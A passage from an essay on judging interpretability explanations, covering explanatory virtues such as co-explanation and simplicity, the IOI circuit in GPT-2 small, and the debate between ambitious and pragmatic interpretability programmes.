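Another option is to give up on a pass mark and ask which of two explanations is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are features that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw the list from several traditions in the philosophy of science, and it includes the following:

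- **Accuracy:** the probability that the explanation gives to the data researchers already have.
- **Fruitfulness:** the probability that it gives to data they didn't have when they devised it.
- **Simplicity:** how few things it refers to, how short its description is, or how short a program could generate it.
- **Co-explanation:** how much better it accounts for observations together than one at a time.
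- **Being hard to vary:** whether any small change would improve it.

For two observations x₁ and x₂ and an explanation E, co-explanation is

log [ P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E)) ]

Suppose two heads each attend to Mary on half of all prompts and to John on the rest. An explanation in which a single signal steers both heads gives a probability of 1/2 that they both attend to Mary. An explanation that treats the heads as independent gives 1/4. The single-signal explanation has a co-explanation of log 2, or about 0.69, and the other has zero, although both explanations predict each head equally well.

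An explanation is hard to vary if no small change increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

Someone who adds a component to a circuit to cover a few more prompts has to show that the better fit is worth the extra complexity. The components that Zhang and colleagues added to the IOI circuit would be a natural test, but the result would depend on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how best to measure simplicity in interpretability is an open question.

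They think circuit explanations are accurate and testable but poor at unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and rarely ask how circuits for different tasks fit together. They rate compact proofs more highly, since these make the trade between accuracy and simplicity explicit. (Jaburi is also an author of the study of rearrangements.)

The best argument for the comparative approach is that scientists can often tell which of two theories is better without knowing how good a theory has to be. The approach also clarifies the choice between the full IOI circuit and the naive one. The naive circuit is simpler and more accurate on ordinary prompts, while the full circuit better predicts the effects of random and class-wise knockouts. Whether that makes the full circuit the better explanation depends on how much weight we give to predictions about a damaged network,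 and the list of virtues doesn't specify those weights.

A circuit may also do better than another and still explain little. Wang and colleagues' greedy search found knockouts where both circuits did badly, so a researcher could prefer the full circuit and still think that neither explains how the network responds to damage. Researchers can use a comparative standard to decide when to replace an explanation, but not when to stop looking for a better one.

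### Facts about networks and aims of explanation

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, because they are about what networks are like. For example, anyone with access to both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could compare their losses word by word to see whether GPT-4's advantage lies in a few crucial places. Another factual question is whether small circuits can ever recover 99% of a model's performance. One commenter on the 2023 debate thought the shortfall reflected real messiness in the models, while another blamed primitive methods that look mainly for linear structure. Better methods might show who is right, although continued failure would be harder to interpret. How far compact proofs can go will depend largely on whether errors in large networks cancel for reasons that someone could state briefly, which is also a factual question.

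Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same measurements. Two researchers could agree that an explanation covers 990 of 1,000 prompts but disagree about whether it is adequate, because one wants to know how the model usually works and the other wants to rule out a rare failure. Experiments can't determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation, or whether an explanation of IOI has to cover damaged networks. Craver and Kaplan's requirement to include all and only the relevant factors doesn't settle these issues either, since which factors are relevant depends on the question being asked.

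The ambitious and pragmatic programmes disagree partly about what is possible with networks and partly about what is worth attempting. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. His critic likes most of the ambitious projects, expects many of them to be useful for future AI systems, and thinks the two of them may not disagree much about what to do. The critic mainly objects to adopting a goal that is probably impossible.

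Further experiments could establish which heads make GPT-2 small choose John when Mary's name is also repeated. Whether an explanation of IOI is incomplete without that fact depends on whether we count such prompts as part of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues defined the task with templates in which only one name occurs twice, so their definition excludes these prompts.
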